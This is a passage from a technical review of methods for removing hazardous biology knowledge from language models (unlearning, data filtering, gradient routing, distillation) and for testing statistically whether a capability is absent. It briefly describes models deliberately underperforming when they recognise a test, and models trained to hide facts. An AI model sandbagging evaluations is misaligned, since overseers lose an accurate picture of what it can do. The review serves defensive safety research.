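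In the relearning test, 200 steps of further training restored nearly all of the accuracy on the biology questions. For RMU and another earlier method, ordinary Wikipedia text was enough. K-FADE resisted Wikipedia text better, but not harmless biology papers. McKinney and colleagues say their method doesn't protect a model whose weights are public. As a control, they retrained the original model, which shows how high the score can go but not how fast it would rise in a model without the knowledge. The Wikipedia result is therefore the best evidence that the older methods left some knowledge in place, because general articles are unlikely to teach a model that much virology in 200 steps. Some of K-FADE's recovery on biology papers could be new learning, though the model would have to learn remarkably quickly.

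K-FADE can still help a developer who keeps the weights private and lets customers fine-tune the model. The developer can save K-FADE's weight changes and add them again after each customer's training. Re-adding the changes lowered the biology score again, even for a model retrained on part of the forget set, and it worked better with K-FADE's changes than with those of the other methods.

### What a failed recovery can mean

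If a capability returns under a properly controlled test, some trace of it remained in the weights. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) give an example with a known training history in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They trained models to behave safely, weakened that behaviour with other training, and then repeated the safety training. The models learned faster the second time. Low safety scores just before the second round would therefore have been a poor measure of what remained from the first.

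If retraining doesn't restore a capability, the capability may still be there, because a test covers only the training that someone tried. Yoon, Hong and colleagues restored nothing with their first retraining set but restored the names with their second. Deeb and Roger expect their own test to miss knowledge if an edit hides each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering some facts would then not uncover the others. They tested one hard case by training a model to hide some birthdays while still reporting others. Retraining raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35 to 83 per cent, but an unlearning method could hide facts more subtly than they did.

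A model may also resist retraining because it has become hard to train, which is what some defences aim for. Deeb and Roger tested one such defence, RepNoise, and after searching through many training settings they recovered as much as they did from the original model. A tester who tried fewer settings might have taken the early failures as evidence of removal. Similarly, Kodama and colleagues' distilled student failed to learn the clause from data on all the clauses but could learn it from examples of that clause alone, so its failure on the mixed data was little evidence of what it was able to learn.

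### Knowledge from fine-tuning is easier to remove

Deeb and Roger got different results for the invented birthdays than for the real facts. With gradient difference and with training on false answers, the recovery rate for the birthdays was below 35 per cent. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, the never-trained control would give about the same rate, so these two methods may really have removed the knowledge. With RMU, most of the birthdays were still recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, but they had only one dataset of this kind.

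In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on two models that read both images and text, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They compared real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, with invented ones that the models had learned through fine-tuning. Under the same unlearning, performance on the invented material collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge from pretraining declined much more slowly.

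Chew and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why pretrained knowledge is harder to remove than fine-tuned knowledge. A developer can always remove fine-tuned knowledge without losing performance elsewhere by going back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier version, and they prove that, under certain assumptions, forgetting it must reduce performance on other things. TOFU and most of the benchmarks for models with images rely on fine-tuned facts, so their results probably overstate how well the methods would remove hazardous knowledge from a real model, where it would usually come from pretraining.

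Chew and colleagues also tested the models on photographs that had not been used for unlearning, and the models often recognised more of the "forgotten" subjects in these than in the photographs that had. Unlearning could also work for one kind of input and have little effect on another. RMU reduced the smaller model's accuracy at identifying forgotten subjects from 75 to 5 per cent when the question came with a picture, but only from 80 to 74 per cent when the question was in text alone.

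## Training a model so that a capability is absent or can be cut out

Unlearning tries to remove a capability that a model already has, and further training usually brings it back. A developer can instead control what a model learns from the start, either by keeping certain text out of the training data or by confining what the model learns from that text to weights that the developer later deletes. A developer can also train a fresh network to imitate an unlearned one. With all of these methods, the evidence that the capability is absent comes from both the record of how the developer made the model and tests of the finished weights.

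If the developer has a complete record of the texts the model was trained on, and none of them covers virology, then no virology text influenced the weights. The model therefore meets the retraining standard automatically, but it may still have the capability.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch to test filtering. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens. The filter was meant to remove text related to biological weapons, and it had two stages:

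1. A word search looked for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, collected for the WMDP benchmark. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks.
2. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, read the documents that the word search had flagged and decided which to remove. The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

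The strong filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. The weak filter did the same for most of training but used the classifier in the final phase, where it removed about 5 per cent of documents instead of 9.

The effect of filtering was hard to measure with the original WMDP biology questions, because always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent and the unfiltered model scored only a little over 50. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and their general knowledge did not noticeably decline.

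They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP documents for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning much better than models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge.

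O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good data, since the WMDP material cost over $200,000 to produce. The result may also overstate how well the filter works, because the filter's word list, the test questions and the attack data all came from the same project. A filter would probably miss more for a hazard that nobody has documented as carefully.

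Filtering lets an auditor search the training data directly. O'Brien and colleagues published their data, code and models, so anyone can look for virology that the filter missed. They note that several leading developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. An auditor would have to trust such a developer's record. Even with public data, the auditor has to trust that the weights came from it, unless someone repeats the training.

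### Text that slips through

A filter that judges whole documents can miss a few relevant sentences in a document about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They used features from a sparse autoencoder to label a sample of text, then trained a small classifier on those labels to mark medical tokens throughout the training data. In the more thorough version, they replaced each marked token with a placeholder, so the model neither saw the token nor learned to predict it.

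At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. The document-filtered model matched an ordinary model trained with about 1/30. If model size and training data grow together, computation grows roughly with the square of model size, so the matching ordinary models would have about 20 million and 330 million parameters, respectively. Both filtered models scored near chance on medical entrance exam questions despite this difference, so a chance score on an exam is weak evidence that a model knows nothing about the subject.

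Labelling mistakes quickly weaken the effect of filtering. The classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11 per cent of tokens. When Rathi and Radford flipped more labels at random, the first few extra errors weakened the effect most. Their remedy is a more aggressive filter, which removes nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text. This reduces the model's general ability, although a larger model can partly make up for it by learning more from the remaining text.

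The same trade-off affects document filters. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it then flagged were hazardous. If the training data contained a million hazardous documents, 20,000 would still get through, nearly as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack.

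### Sending knowledge to weights that will be deleted

Another option is to let the model train on the unwanted text, but control which weights it changes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by altering backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight contributed to an error. Backpropagation starts at the output and moves backwards through the network. If a neuron $v$ feeds into later neurons $u$, gradient routing computes

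$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_u \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v},$$

where $L$ is the loss and the developer chooses each $\alpha_{vu}$ separately for each piece of text. Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 stops the error signal on that connection. The model's predictions use the whole network as usual.

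In their largest test, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "influenza", and sent the updates from these tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. When they deleted those neurons after training, the loss rose sharply on both WMDP biology text (by 1.69) and general educational text (by 1.94).

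They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text, then tried to restore its virology capability with 20 steps on two WMDP documents. Afterward, the loss was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on the biology text, but only 0.032 higher on general text. Excluding the 20 chosen tokens reduced the biology increase only slightly, to 0.171, so the method removed more than the ability to predict those tokens.

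The damage to virology was therefore selective but small. A rise of 0.182 means that the model's probability for the correct next token fell by about 17 per cent on average (as a geometric mean), compared with 3 per cent for general text. An attacker would also use more than two documents. The test shows that gradient routing can concentrate knowledge in chosen neurons, but not that the remaining network lacks virology knowledge.

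Cloud and colleagues also ran a more direct check on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other half. They then trained a separate "certificate" network to rebuild every digit from the second half alone. For 0 to 4, it produced almost the same blurry image every time, which suggests that the second half held little information about those digits. The check is reliable only if the certificate network can find any information that is there, which the simple classifier of Samanta and colleagues could not do.

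### Closing a leak

Selective gradient masking, the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, fixes a leak in gradient routing. Consider a network with one input $x$ and two neurons, whose output is $y = u_1 w_1 x + u_2 w_2 x$. Both $w$ weights are 1, both $u$ weights are 0.5 and $x$ is 1, so $y$ is 1. A virology example says that the answer should be 2, and we want only the second neuron to learn from it. With squared error (halved, as is usual) and a step size of 0.1, one step of training changes the first neuron's weights as follows:

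| Method | $w_1$ | $u_1$ | Output after deleting the second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the example | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary training | 1.05 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| Gradient routing | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Selective gradient masking | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gradient routing stops the error signal at a neuron, which protects the weights leading into it. The weights leading out of it still change, because the signal reaches them before it reaches the neuron. Selective gradient masking computes all the updates normally, then cancels the updates to every weight the developer plans to keep.

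Shilov and colleagues reserve a few neurons and attention heads for the unwanted knowledge and treat the training text in three ways:

- On text labelled as unwanted, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- On text that is clearly harmless, the reserved weights count as zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On all other text, training proceeds as usual.

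At the end of training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The unlabelled text makes the guarantee weaker than it is for filtering. When the network trains on this text, the reserved weights affect its predictions and therefore how the other weights change, so hazardous text can still influence the weights that remain. The developer could prevent this by treating all unlabelled text as harmless and setting the reserved weights to zero while training on it. The remaining weights would then turn out much as they would with filtering, but any hazardous text without a label would train them directly.

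### Why missing labels do less harm

Training on unlabelled text as usual also makes these methods robust to missing labels. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved neurons have learned to predict virology from labelled examples, they also help to predict unlabelled virology, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct. In one test, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to a single number in the model's internal activity. The tokens most closely aligned with that number later included "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Texas".

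Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a model with 64 million parameters that learned English and Spanish from children's stories. They wanted to remove the model's Spanish but left 20 per cent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. If they had filtered out the labelled Spanish instead, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens in full. The leak was smaller in larger models, but they tested only models with 8 million to 64 million parameters.

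They also tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using the labels of an ordinary article classifier. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For the same performance on other topics, selective gradient masking removed more biology than either filter, but reaching that performance took about 5 per cent more computation than ordinary training. Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model did:

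| Method | Steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning after training) | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the last two models needed about two thirds as much as the ordinary model had seen, whereas the unlearned model needed only a tenth. Part of the masked model's resistance may come from its slightly weaker general ability. When Shilov and colleagues adjusted for this, its later recovery looked like that of the weakly filtered model.

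*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to larger models, with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds small modules for virology, cyber-security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After one training run, the developer can switch each module on or off, which gives 16 versions of the model. Filtering would need a separate training run for each version.

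To measure what remains with a module switched off, Roland and colleagues find the point in an ordinary model's training when it predicted the same text equally well. A score of 1 means the model predicts the text as well as the fully trained ordinary model. When half of the labels were missing, an 800-million-parameter GRAM model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtered models. A score of 0.60 is still far from zero, but predicting a virology paper takes a lot of grammar and general science, which the model needs for other texts, so we can't tell from the score how much knowledge of virology is left.

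With GRAM, the training record is also much weaker evidence that a capability is absent. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, about half of the batches of virology text updated the shared weights, because this makes the model better at virology when the module is on. Showing that the capability is absent when the module is off therefore depends on experiments. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtered models at every size, including after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens per subject.

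### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Filtering and localisation both require the developer to choose the unwanted subjects before training. If someone recognises a new hazard afterwards, the developer has to train the model again. Distillation, by contrast, can start from a finished model.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that training an existing model to behave as if it lacks a capability can leave it able to relearn that capability quickly. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave nearly the same predictions in both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A network with random starting weights, trained to imitate the same English-only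 model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. A test of the two imitators' outputs before fine-tuning could hardly have shown which one would learn Korean faster.

In practice, the developer lacks a model trained without the hazardous text, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. A student network learns to copy the teacher's predictions on ordinary training text. Because the student's weights start out random, it can't inherit knowledge, such as virology, that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't affect those predictions. This worked with several unlearning methods, and in some cases the student resisted relearning nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

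The argument assumes that the teacher's predictions contain no trace of the capability. In a test that aimed to remove multiplication and division, a teacher unlearned with RMU still got 6.8 per cent of these problems right, while one unlearned by another method got 1.3 per cent. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning than the other teacher's student. An auditor could in principle inspect every prediction that the student learned from, but a faint trace spread over billions of predictions would be hard to notice.

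Training a new network also takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model's weights instead of replacing them, then repair the model by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the original to discard and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, this is a completely new start. On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting they report was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

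Lee and colleagues' most realistic test used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and the WMDP questions on biology and cyber-security. They set $\alpha$ to 0.25 and $\beta$ to 0, which multiplies every weight by 0.75. This leaves the direction of the weights unchanged, so we can't argue that the old knowledge could not have carried over to the new model. The method slowed relearning but lowered scores on a broad knowledge test by almost 5 per cent. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little text, equal to only 0.015 per cent of its original training data.

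### Capabilities that can come from elsewhere

Even a perfect filter might not remove a capability, because the model could work out the missing knowledge from the remaining data. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, so a filter broad enough to remove all that knowledge could make the model useless for biology. They hope that localisation can remove a narrower set of abilities, but Roland and colleagues accept that some capabilities may overlap too much for any method to separate them. A small model probably can't work out missing virology from general principles, but a much more capable one might, which these experiments don't test.

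O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best for precise facts found in a small share of documents. It has been less reliable against tendencies that require no specialised knowledge, such as writing abusive text. A filter is therefore more likely to prevent a model from knowing how to culture a particular virus than from being willing to help someone do it.

A user can also supply the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The model might still help a user by explaining a paper or combining it with others, although someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, but no defence held up on the same test after the models were fine-tuned. Anyone who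 claims that a filtered model lacks a capability therefore has to specify whether the model can search for documents.

A company that keeps its weights private could use this weakness to give trusted researchers a model with access to a virology library and give everyone else the same model without the library.

### Whether the results hold for larger models

The largest model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the largest models with published weights. The trend so far is encouraging, since Rathi and Radford found, as did Roland and colleagues, that the gap between filtered and ordinary models widened as the models grew. Larger models get more of their advantage on a specialised subject from text about that subject, so removing the text weakens them more on that subject.

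The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a handful it finds with a search tool. Research on data poisoning partly supports this worry, since the number of malicious examples needed to affect a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at each of their two largest sizes, and they treat one result at 5 billion parameters as an anomaly because it was far off the trend. They also didn't test whether their modules stay separate after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

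## What tests can show, and how developers argue that a deployed model lacks a capability

When a developer releases a language model, outsiders usually have no training record to search or proof to check, so they can only give the model tasks and see whether it fails. Developers also rely heavily on failed tasks when they argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A long run of failures supports a precise statistical claim, but a narrower one than "the model can't do this".

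### How many failures it takes

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It then fails $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with confidence $1-\alpha$ that $p$ is below some limit $p_0$, we need so many failures that a model at the limit would rarely have produced them:

$$(1-p_0)^n \le \alpha.$$

For a limit of 1 in 100 and 95 per cent confidence, $n$ is 299. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence, it is 29,956. At this confidence level, $n$ is approximately $3/p_0$. The company whose edited model failed ten thousand virology questions can therefore claim only that the model's success rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

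*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats the problem as a one-sided test that also allows for a few successes. With a limit of 1 success in 10,000 attempts, a single success raises the number of trials needed from 29,956 to about 47,400. Requiring no successes can also fail a model that is within the limit. A model that succeeds once in 20,000 attempts, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 29,956 trials without a success.

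A longer test can allow a few successes. Suppose we want a model with a true success rate of 1 in 100,000 to pass at least 95 per cent of the time. A test of fixed length needs about 63,000 trials and allows two successes. In a sequential test, we check the evidence after every trial and stop as soon as it is strong enough. With the same error rates, we could stop after about 32,700 trials if the model never succeeded, and each success would add about 25,600 trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their sequential procedure needs up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

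Testing for several capabilities takes even more trials. If a developer tests for ten dangerous capabilities and accepts a 5 per cent chance of error on each, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one can reach 40 per cent. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by ten, which raises the number of trials needed to about 53,000 per capability.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations. They found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability were underpowered, meaning they had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

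### What a clean result is worth

All these numbers apply only to the set of prompts the tester sampled from. If a tester draws 29,956 questions at random from a question bank, the limit applies to that bank, but not to requests from an attacker, who will choose whatever wording works. The trials also have to be independent. Thirty thousand rewordings of a hundred questions may provide little more evidence than a hundred trials, because a model that misses a question in one form will often miss it in the others.

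Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose we think a model is equally likely to produce harmful output once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. We then run 520 prompts, the size of a well-known set of harmful requests called AdvBench, and see no harm. This multiplies the odds on the higher rate by

$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77,$$

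so its probability falls only from 50 to about 44 per cent. If the two candidate rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same clean result would cut the probability of the higher one to about 7 per cent. The test is therefore good evidence about common harms and poor evidence about rare ones. Kaur, who works at a security company, compared eight sets of safety tests with this standard. They were large enough for frequent kinds of harm but too small by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones.

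Improving the test helps more than adding prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a skilled team can get harmful output from 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of safe ones. A single failure by that team is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful output in the 1-in-1,000 case. A team that succeeds against 90 per cent of both kinds provides no evidence either way. To find out which kind of team it has, a developer would need to test the team on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and these are hard to obtain for catastrophic capabilities.

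Kaur separates claims about how often a model does something from claims about whether it can do it. One reproducible success is almost enough to show that it can, but never seeing the behavior on ordinary prompts, however many are tried, is very little evidence that it can't. Uddin and colleagues give a more formal reason for the same caution by proving that no fixed set of tests on outputs can certify that something has been removed from a model. Any guarantee about untested tasks needs an assumption about how they relate to the tested ones. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when such an assumption is enough.

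### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Most language models generate text partly at random, so one safe answer to a question doesn't mean the next will be safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that many more questions eventually got a harmful answer when asked repeatedly than when asked once. The probability of a harmful answer was small, so measuring it directly would have taken a great many samples.

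Importance sampling reduces that number by oversampling inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output. To correct for the oversampling, it counts each success as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a success, where $p(x)$ is the ordinary probability of input $x$ and $q(x)$ is its probability under the new sampling method.

Suppose an output appears only when a prompt contains three particular words, and each word turns up independently in 1 prompt in 100. The output then appears for one prompt in a million. If we write prompts in which each word appears half the time, one prompt in eight produces the output. We weight each of these successes by $(0.01/0.5)^3 = 0.000008$, and an eighth of that is the true rate of one in a million. A hundred such prompts are enough for a rough estimate, which would take millions of prompts at the original word frequencies.

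*Estimating Tail Risks* applies this to answers instead of prompts. It draws the answers from a less safe model, which produces harmful text more often, and corrects for the difference. The method needed 5 per cent as many samples as ordinary testing.

Wu and Hilton compared several methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random prompts of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words, and chose next tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion prompts. They could check the estimates because they had also run each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

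Importance sampling did best, but it works only if it can find inputs that produce the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular result, but we can easily estimate the probability of that result by treating the function's output as random.

They therefore also tried a method that works even if none of the sampled prompts produces the rare output. It records the activity just before the model's final step on $n$ prompts and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make $n^2$ artificial records, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 prompts, and counts how many would produce the output. In the tests, this did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

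The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Suppose the output needs both parts to be unusually large, and each is large in 1 in 1,000 prompts. The method estimates that the output occurs in 1 in 1,000,000 prompts. But the true rate is zero if the two are never large together, and 1 in 1,000 if they always are. The estimate can be too high or too low, so it isn't sound, unlike a verifier's bound.

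Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the recombination method tends to overestimate the rarest outputs, while importance sampling often misses them and returns zero. They propose a method that works in stages. It starts with many examples of the model's internal activity, keeps those closest to producing the rare output, generates new examples near them, and repeats. If a tenth survive at each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method was more accurate than recombination on two of the three models and about as accurate on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. For claiming that a behaviour is absent, a method that tends to overestimate is probably preferable.

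Testing in stages doesn't require access to the model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a second model to generate prompts and concentrate their tests on those that produce increasingly severe behaviour. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, respond in ways that consume extreme amounts of computing resources. But these estimates apply to the generated prompts, and real users may send quite different ones.

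### Estimates from the weights alone

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to estimate such probabilities without running the model at all. For example, given a sum of 100 numbers, each between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic proves only that the sum is at most 100. But if the numbers are independent and spread evenly over their range, the sum exceeds 30 less than once in a million times. Gross and colleagues also proposed giving up a guarantee to get a more informative number.

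In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) carry this kind of estimate through a network. For each layer, they calculate the neurons' average values, how the values vary together, and some measures of how far those values depart from a bell curve. They tested the method on networks with 256 ordinary neurons per layer. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than those samples could measure, with a typical error under 30 per cent.

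These networks were untrained, with random weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center explains why training makes the problem harder. The method starts with bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them, but training can make particular, more complicated departures matter a great deal. An estimator would then need a way to identify which ones to track.

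*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models that the Center published in January 2026, shows how soon this becomes difficult. The models do tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. For one with 10 parameters and lists of two numbers, researchers calculated from the weights that it should fail about once in 13,000 times. This closely matched its measured error rate, which would have taken tens of thousands of samples to find. For one with 32 parameters, their calculation was roughly as efficient as sampling. They have put substantial effort into a third, with 432 parameters and lists of ten numbers, and can explain what several of its neurons compute, but they can't yet use this to estimate its accuracy as well as sampling does. They say that doing so would be a major breakthrough, though frontier language models have billions of times as many parameters.

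### Getting a model's best performance

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance by improving the prompts, adding tools, allowing more attempts or training it a little further. A tester who skips elicitation measures what the model does by default and may miss most of what it can do.

The ARC Prize Foundation (unrelated to the Alignment Research Center) runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. In September 2026 it published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the puzzle to the model and carries out its moves, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. A tester with only the standard harness might have concluded that more than a third of the benchmark was beyond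 the model. The lower score is fairer for comparing models, but anyone trying to show that a model can't do something needs the higher one, and even then another set-up might do better.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) uses a mathematical model to show how large the resulting underestimate can be. It ranks capabilities by how dangerous they are and supposes that testers reliably detect the less dangerous ones but have only a 10 per cent chance of detecting each one above a certain level. The testers' estimate then falls further below the AI model's true capabilities as the AI model improves. If an AI model had four separate capabilities above that level, the testers would miss all four about 66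 per cent of the time.

A model may also fail on purpose. Kaur notes that if a model recognises a test and follows a single policy of underperforming, extra trials add little evidence, because the same policy determines all the results. Further training can counter this. Deeb and Roger used it to recover birthdays that they had trained a model to hide. Relearning tests on edited models are the same kind of elicitation.

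A developer can make the problem more manageable by claiming only that nobody with less than a certain amount of skill, money and time could get a capability out of the model. This claim is reasonable if several independent teams with larger budgets than that have tried hard and failed. The developer needs to revise it whenever someone publishes a better technique. It provides little assurance about a model whose weights are public, because attackers can keep working on the model for years.

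### When a trial finds no difference

For biological weapons, whether a model helps a person do laboratory work matters more than whether it can answer questions. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks related to making a virus, and let only some of them use language models. About four people with a model completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with about five without one (6.6 per cent).

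Hong and colleagues combined the results of the separate tasks and estimated that using a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with the models reducing success by about a quarter or more than doubling it, so they do not prove that the models were no help.

So few people finished that a trial of this size was unlikely to detect even a large effect on completion. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent, it would have needed more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as it had. The trial did give useful evidence that models from mid-2025 hadn't turned most novices into competent virologists, but a repeat with current models might turn out differently.

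### The inability argument

Developers need a way to combine all this evidence into a decision. Engineers in other dangerous industries write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case based on what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument. The model's risk is acceptable, on this argument, because the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. Goemans and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out a version for cyber-attacks. It breaks the main claim down as follows, with examples added here for illustration:

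1. The developer claims that the model has no cyber capability that poses an unacceptable risk.
2. It lists risk models, which describe how someone could cause harm with the model. An unskilled criminal might use it to break into a hospital's network.
3. For each risk model, it chooses proxy tasks that testers can run safely, such as breaking into a practice network.
4. It defines the settings for these tasks, including the model's tools, the number of attempts and any human help.
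5. It runs the tests and shows that the results support the claim.

The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well after release. A model that can't break into the hospital's network is no danger to that network, even if it tries. The argument also applies to a complete system with its tools, even one too large for any verifier to handle.

The argument is that a model capable of the real attack would succeed at the proxy task, so a model that fails the proxy task isn't capable of the attack. This holds only if the proxy is no harder than the attack. If the practice network has an unusual defence that no hospital uses, a model could fail there and still succeed against the hospital. Choosing a proxy also raises the specification problem again, because nobody can define "helps with virology" exactly enough to prove that a set of tasks covers it.

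The sample-size formula deals only with the last step. Suppose a developer is 95 per cent confident in each of four claims: it has listed every serious risk, the proxies are suitable, its elicitation was good enough, and the test results are reliable. If these doubts are independent, its confidence in the whole argument is only about 81 per cent, and running more trials can't raise it much.

### What developers claimed in 2026

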